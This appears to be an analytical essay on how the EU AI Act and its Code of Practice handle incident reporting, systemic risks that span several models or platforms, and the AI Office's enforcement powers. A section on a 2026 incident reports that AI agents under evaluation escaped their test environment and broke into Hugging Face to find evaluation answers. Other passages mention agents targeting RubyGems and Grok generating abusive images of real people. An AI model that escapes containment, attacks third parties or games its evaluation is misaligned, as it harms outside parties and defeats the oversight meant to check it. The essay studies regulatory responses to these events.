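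The recruitment tool's bias against gaps in employment is such a pattern. Suppose the tool shortlists half of all applicants without a gap and 40% of otherwise similar applicants with one. An employer with 200 applications has about ten from people with a gap, so it shortlists four of them instead of five, a difference no one could distinguish from chance. To detect the bias reliably, an analyst would need roughly 390 applicants with a gap and as many without, which would take the records of about 39 such employers. The software firm has enough customers for this, but it would need permission to use their data.

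The rules on timing make this worse. Taylor Wessing says the deadlines for high-risk systems start to run once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Investigators in a hospital can often establish this link from one patient's records, but bias can be linked to a system only through statistics, so the deadlines don't start to run until someone has calculated them.

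A provider could reasonably doubt that gradual harm to mental health is an "incident" at all, even if it affects thousands of users. Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening for a year, sees friends less and less, and becomes seriously depressed. The Code expressly includes serious harm to mental health, and it accepts approximate start and end dates. But the user was probably lonely before using the chatbot, no single conversation caused the harm, and the chatbot may never have malfunctioned.

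The Act's definition of a serious incident does not exclude gradual harm, since it covers indirect causes and an infringement of rights can last for months. A software firm that found its tool had unlawfully disadvantaged women for a year could hardly avoid reporting this on the grounds that the discrimination had no single date. It is harder to discover such harm in the first place, and the Act's incident rules depend on someone having noticed it.

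Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory that reports a serious incident includes related patterns from its monitoring, such as combined data on near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents). If it finds a pattern without a serious incident, it has to address the pattern through its risk assessment and Model Report instead. That is a sensible way to handle harm that builds slowly, provided the harm counts as a systemic risk. If it does not, the signatory may have nothing to report under either procedure.

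### The break-in at Hugging Face

The reporting duty had its first prominent test in July 2026, after a sudden incident. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026).

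Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Gao reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had a similar incident, had both informed the Commission before the events became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office, but gives no date.

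Both accounts may be partly true. The AI Office treats what providers send it as confidential, so a member of Parliament could well have learned of the break-in from a blog even though officials already knew about it. Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI had met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks. As of 24 July, neither company had published the exact date of the attack, and the deadline depends in any case on when OpenAI realised its models were involved.

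It is less certain that OpenAI had to report the break-in at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is placed on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, raises this exemption and notes that Article 55(1)(c) is tied to market access. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits this case poorly because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. These agents reached the outside world because their containment failed.

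The better argument for a duty to report is that one of the models was apparently already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two involved. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" a model's release, so it would not protect Sol, even if it protected the unreleased model that took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That would be strange, because an unreleased model is often more capable than the ones on the market, and the company hit by an attack suffers the same damage whether or not the model has been released.

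It is also unclear when a cyberattack counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by four outcomes, and a cyberattack is not one of them. Someone therefore has to show that the attack caused one, such as serious harm to property or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters expected signatories to report them. But the Code adopts the Act's definitions where they exist, so the deadline does not make every cyberattack a serious incident.

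OpenAI seems to interpret the duty fairly narrowly. According to Euractiv, it did not file a formal report on an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. It also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. Independent security researchers brought the RubyGems case to light, although the agents were OpenAI's own. Outsiders can therefore be the ones to reveal what happened even when a model provider has far better access to the facts than it would have with a customer's product.

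The AI Office has since asked providers about this more directly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that its formal requests for information cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies by 6 December and could open formal probes before the end of the month. The question about monitoring matters beyond these two cases because the answers may show the AI Office how little some providers know about the products that contain their models.

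## Risks that no single provider can see, and the Commission's powers

Probably the most serious objection to Article 55 is that every provider could comply fully while nobody assessed some large-scale risks. The article requires each provider to assess its own model, but these risks arise only when several models fail in the same way, or when a model becomes part of a large platform or a public institution. Even a provider that knew exactly how its customers used its model would know little about its competitors' models.

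That conclusion holds only if nobody else assesses these risks. The Commission supervises all the providers and receives a Model Report from every Code signatory that has a systemic-risk model, so it may be able to combine what each provider sees.

### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues describe four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: a single model, several models, a model combined with a platform, and a model combined with an institution. A single model creates systemic risk when many companies depend on it and share its faults. Their example is a leading language model whose bias distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The 25,000 lost shortlist places are another example. Article 55 suits this kind of risk fairly well because one provider can correct the model, even if that provider has trouble seeing the harm.

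Several models create systemic risk when they fail together. Hacker and colleagues give the example of financial institutions whose models were trained on similar data. In a crisis, the models might all recommend selling at once and deepen the market's fall.

Recruitment tools that run on different providers' models could wrongly reject the same people. Suppose a nurse applies to three hospitals whose tools run on three different providers' models, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, all three tools reject one suitable applicant in 1,000, or 100 out of 100,000. If the models learned the same prejudice from similar training data and reject the same people, all three tools reject one in ten, or 10,000 out of 100,000. Each provider's own tests show a 10% error rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to give the same applications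 to all three models and compare the rejections.

At the level of institutions, Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have patrolled one more heavily, so 60% of recorded offences come from that district. A tool that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60% of them there, and the police will again record about 60% of offences there. The new records then seem to confirm the tool's advice. If the language model inside the tool summarises the records accurately, its provider could test the model for years without finding a fault.

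These examples support the claim that an assessment of one model can miss some risks. But not all of these risks are systemic in the Act's sense. Simple trading programs can also all sell at once, and a patrol tool hardly needs a leading model. If a risk is no greater with the most advanced models, it falls outside Article 3(65) on the level reading of "specific", and a provider would not have to assess it even with complete information. The objection is more serious for risks that do depend on advanced capabilities, such as failures among large numbers of autonomous agents from different providers, which Hacker and colleagues also mention.

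### Grok and the images on X

Hacker and colleagues call Grok's production of sexualised images on X "a nearly perfect example" of a model joined to a platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by year-end.

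Much less advanced image generators could already make fake nude pictures. X combined the photographs, a tool that anyone could use with a short written request, and an audience. Testing the model could show how often it carried out such requests, but not how widely the pictures would spread. Their spread could be measured in a study of illegal content on X, though such a study might treat them like any other upload, without examining where they came from.

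Two sets of rules applied. As a very large online platform, X must assess its systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. xAI, which develops Grok, had signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among its examples for signatories to consider. But xAI could have argued that the risk was not specific to the most capable models, since older image generators also posed it.

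X was therefore the company with the clearer duty, and it did not assess the chatbot. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. In one of them, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classifies its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle finds that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. If that is right, X did not fully comply, and the case is not strictly an example of harm despite compliance. It does show how easily two companies can both leave out a risk when each decides what its own assessment includes.

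### A presumption without an assessment

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118 AI Act*), models are subject to the risk-management framework of the Digital Services Act to the extent that they are embedded in very large platforms or search engines. The corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the models.

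The presumption sensibly spares companies from assessing the same risk twice, but in the Grok case X never made the first assessment. Read literally, the recital bases the presumption on the platform being subject to the Digital Services Act, whether or not it has done what that law requires. The exception for risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover does not help either, because that law plainly covers illegal images. On this reading, xAI could still benefit from the presumption.

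There are good reasons to reject that reading. The presumption appears in a recital, which cannot release a provider from a duty in Article 55, and evidence can rebut it. Three reports that do not mention the chatbot are strong evidence against it. The presumption also covers only the embedded model, so it would not apply to people who use Grok through a separate app or a programming interface.

Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies combine the two assessments. The platform would have to consider how AI changes each of its existing risks, and the model's provider would have to consider what happens to the model's output on the platform. Both would also have to look for risks that neither the model nor the platform creates alone. For example, Microsoft would have to consider how the model in its Bing search engine changes what people find and how many of them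 see each error, as well as the model's safety scores.

### What the Omnibus changed for platforms

The 2026 Omnibus gave the Commission more of the supervision of such combinations. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* gives its AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of a designated very large platform or search engine, or that are themselves such a service. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology laws, this took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission now supervises X as a platform, the model behind Grok, and the chatbot that connects them.

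Different teams within the Commission enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 of the Omnibus makes the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for AI systems on large platforms. The staff enforcing that act may ask the AI Office for its opinion but do not have to. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

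The recital also allows authorities to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". If the platform team obtained X's internal tests of Grok, the AI Office could not use them without the company's consent. It would have to know the tests existed and request them itself under the AI Act. This limit protects companies from handing over documents for one purpose and being fined for another, but it is awkward when the risk comes from combining a model and a platform, because each team then holds only part of the evidence.

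The arrangement now matters beyond social networks because ChatGPT is also on the Commission's list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first place to look for risks from one of the world's most popular chatbots is therefore a report that OpenAI writes under platform law. If OpenAI interprets the scope of that report as narrowly as X did, the AI Office may learn little from it.

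The Omnibus also amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban the marketing of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. It extends to systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. It applies however advanced the system is and whatever its effect on the market, so it will be much easier than Article 55 to apply to a tool like Grok. But lawmakers wrote it after the harm had occurred, and it does nothing about the next harmful combination of a model and a platform. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones.

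The Commission has investigated X over Grok under the Digital Services Act. It had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle urged it to clarify which related systems a platform must include in its reports. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million at the end of 2025. It accepted X's proposed remedies in that case on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The Commission could not yet fine a model provider under the AI Act when users were making the images.

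### Eight acceptable risks

The objection also assumes that each provider looks only at its own model. This is broadly true, but the Code does not let signatories ignore other models. Appendix 1.3.3 lists interactions with other AI models and systems among the possible sources of systemic risk. In its published answer on AI agents, the European Commission cites this point as one of several places where the Code deals with agents. The evidence that signatories gather independently of their own model may also concern other companies' models.

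These requirements narrow the gap. Suppose a provider sells a model for shopping agents, and many shops use a competitor's model for their sales agents. The provider can buy access to the competitor's model, have the two models negotiate a few thousand times and see whether they settle on absurd prices. A signatory that tested its agent only with human customers would miss an obvious source of risk.

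The provider still cannot see most of what its competitors know. Their Model Reports and incident reports go to the AI Office in confidence, and their logs stay on their own servers. Research papers and incident databases contain only what someone has discovered and published. In the three-hospital example, a provider could run the same applications through its competitors' models, but it would need a reason to suspect that the errors coincide.

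Each signatory decides whether the risk from its own model is acceptable, and better information would not stop these risks from adding up. Suppose eight providers each accept a 1% chance per year that their model will help someone cause a certain kind of disaster. If all eight are exactly at their limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 7.7% a year. With 20 providers, it would be about 18%. The Union would then face a risk that perhaps none of the providers would have accepted for a single model, even though each had stayed within its limit.

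The calculation probably overstates the total, since someone who gets help from one model has less need of the others. But neither Article 55 nor the Code requires a provider to lower its limit because competitors have released similar models. A provider could not easily do so anyway, because it does not know its competitors' estimates. Only the AI Office, which receives the Model Reports, could add up the estimates.

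### Requests, evaluations and orders

The Commission has considerable powers over model providers. The hospital example shows most clearly how far these powers help with combined risks. Suppose the AI Office suspects that the three models reject the same nurses.

The Commission could begin with *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets it request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. A question about how a provider tested for bias, or how it took other companies' models into account, would fit this purpose. A general survey of how the models on the market resemble one another would be harder to justify, because the power concerns the compliance of one provider.

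The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, offers a way around this limit. On a well-founded request from the panel, the Commission may ask a provider for information that the panel needs for its own tasks, which include warning of systemic risks, even if nobody suspects that provider of a breach. Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The article refers to a single model and requires the alert to include a contact point for its provider, so it does not fit a risk that arises from three models together. The panel could instead send three alerts that refer to one another.

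The AI Office could then test the models itself. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, and also "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". The second power is more useful here because it does not require a suspected breach. An alert from the panel typically prompts such an investigation but is not required. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, can appoint independent experts, and can demand access through a programming interface or even to source code. The law might require a separate evaluation of each of the three models, but Article 92 does not forbid the AI Office from using the same 1,000 applications in all three and comparing the results.

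If the models do share the bias, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. According to AGORA, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to mitigate a systemic risk at Union level if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The provision on ordering compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so the Commission will normally have to evaluate a model, which takes time and experts, before it can order better mitigation. It can also discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

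The three providers in the example could each reduce their model's bias. It is less clear what the Commission could order if several models recommended selling shares at the same time. Each recommendation might be sound for the client who receives it and harmful only because many others receive it too. No model would then be faulty, and ordering one provider to give worse advice would be arbitrary. Financial supervisors are probably better placed to act, because they can set rules for the banks that follow the advice.

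Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The paper gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to those refusals as well.

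### From the model to the finished system

Article 75 lets the AI Office supervise most of a model provider's own AI systems, such as its chatbot, as well as the model, so the Office can follow a risk from the model into the system. If such a system is high-risk, its provider will have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office strong powers over these systems. The new *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets it inspect business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff, and order a company to preserve data. The powers do not cover systems that other companies build on the same model, such as the 50 recruitment tools, unless those systems run on a very large platform.

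Several of the exceptions in Article 75 concern the public institutions and sectors where Hacker and colleagues see structural risks. National authorities keep control of AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and of certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves. This makes sense, because a national supervisor will know more about its country's courts than an office in Brussels. But it means that the authority overseeing the system is not the one that knows most about the underlying model.

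Article 75(3) partly fills that gap. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority examining a police tool could find out, for instance, whether the provider had tested the model on crime records. But the authority must already be investigating a particular system and have exhausted other ways of getting the information, so the procedure is of little use for discovering a pattern across ten countries.

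### The first requests and the people who read the answers

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers over models took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" approach of the preceding months. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

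The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from others and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". A model provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission to ignore the questions.

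Sending questions to many providers at once may matter more than any single answer. If the AI Office asked all of them how they monitor the use of their models, it can compare the replies, spot any company that overlooks a risk the others take seriously, and look for shared weaknesses. Before the powers took effect, Christoph argued that requests to all signatories would establish a routine baseline, while waiting for a scandal would signal that the regulator only reacts to problems.

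The AI Office has few people to read the answers properly. Stan reported in July 2026 that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. If the unit did not grow, the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the computation threshold by the end of 2028 would mean roughly three to eight models per person. Many of those models will be unremarkable, but staff will still have to determine which ones. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 36, because other units also work on these models, but the difference is large.

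The Omnibus has since added AI systems on large platforms to the AI Office's work. Under Recital 29, the Commission should give the office adequate resources and enough permanent expert staff, but the recital sets no number and does not change the EU budget. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, so the AI Office cannot easily hire outside help.

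The Commission also still has to adopt detailed rules on its proceedings concerning AI systems, including companies' access to the file and limitation periods. In November, the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft rules in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. Such protection matters for combined risks because a hospital or software firm that uses several models may be the first to notice that they fail in the same way.

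The Digital Services Act is a useful guide to the likely pace of enforcement. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but issued its first fine only in December 2025. At the same speed, the first fine for a model provider would come towards the end of 2028, when the model might already be out of use. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience with competition law. But early proceedings can change companies' behaviour long before a fine, and he believes this happened with the platforms.

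### Who combines the evidence

The Commission's known steps since August have mostly concerned one company at a time. Its inquiry into the break-ins by AI agents is a partial exception, because the Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about similar incidents. The AI Office can read both companies' confidential replies, while each company can read only its own. The Office could look for a common cause, such as test environments that rely on the same kind of software, and warn every other provider. There is no public sign yet that it has done so.

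Authorities in neighbouring fields already compile evidence across companies. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) covers both very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act requires such a report every year, but the AI Act does not require a comparable one on general-purpose models. In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board's warning about cyber risks concerned frontier models in general rather than one provider's product. These bodies show that a shared assessment is possible, but its quality depends on the companies' own information, so a report compiled from X's risk assessments would not have mentioned Grok.

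The AI Office could start with a small test, giving the same 1,000 job applications to ten leading models and comparing their decisions. It could buy ordinary access to most of the models without using its formal powers. The same approach would work for medical questions or for instructions hidden in invoices. Choosing what to test is harder than running the tests, but the Model Reports and incident reports should provide some ideas. The AI Office could also add up the providers' risk estimates for each of the four specified systemic risks, although providers that describe a risk as "moderate" would first have to give a figure.

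Such comparisons would not have revealed the danger of Grok on X, which depended on the platform's audience as much as on the model. To find risks of that kind, the AI Office needs the platform's data and staff who understand how posts spread. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may have both, but for now the AI Office can use the data they have collected only if the company consents.
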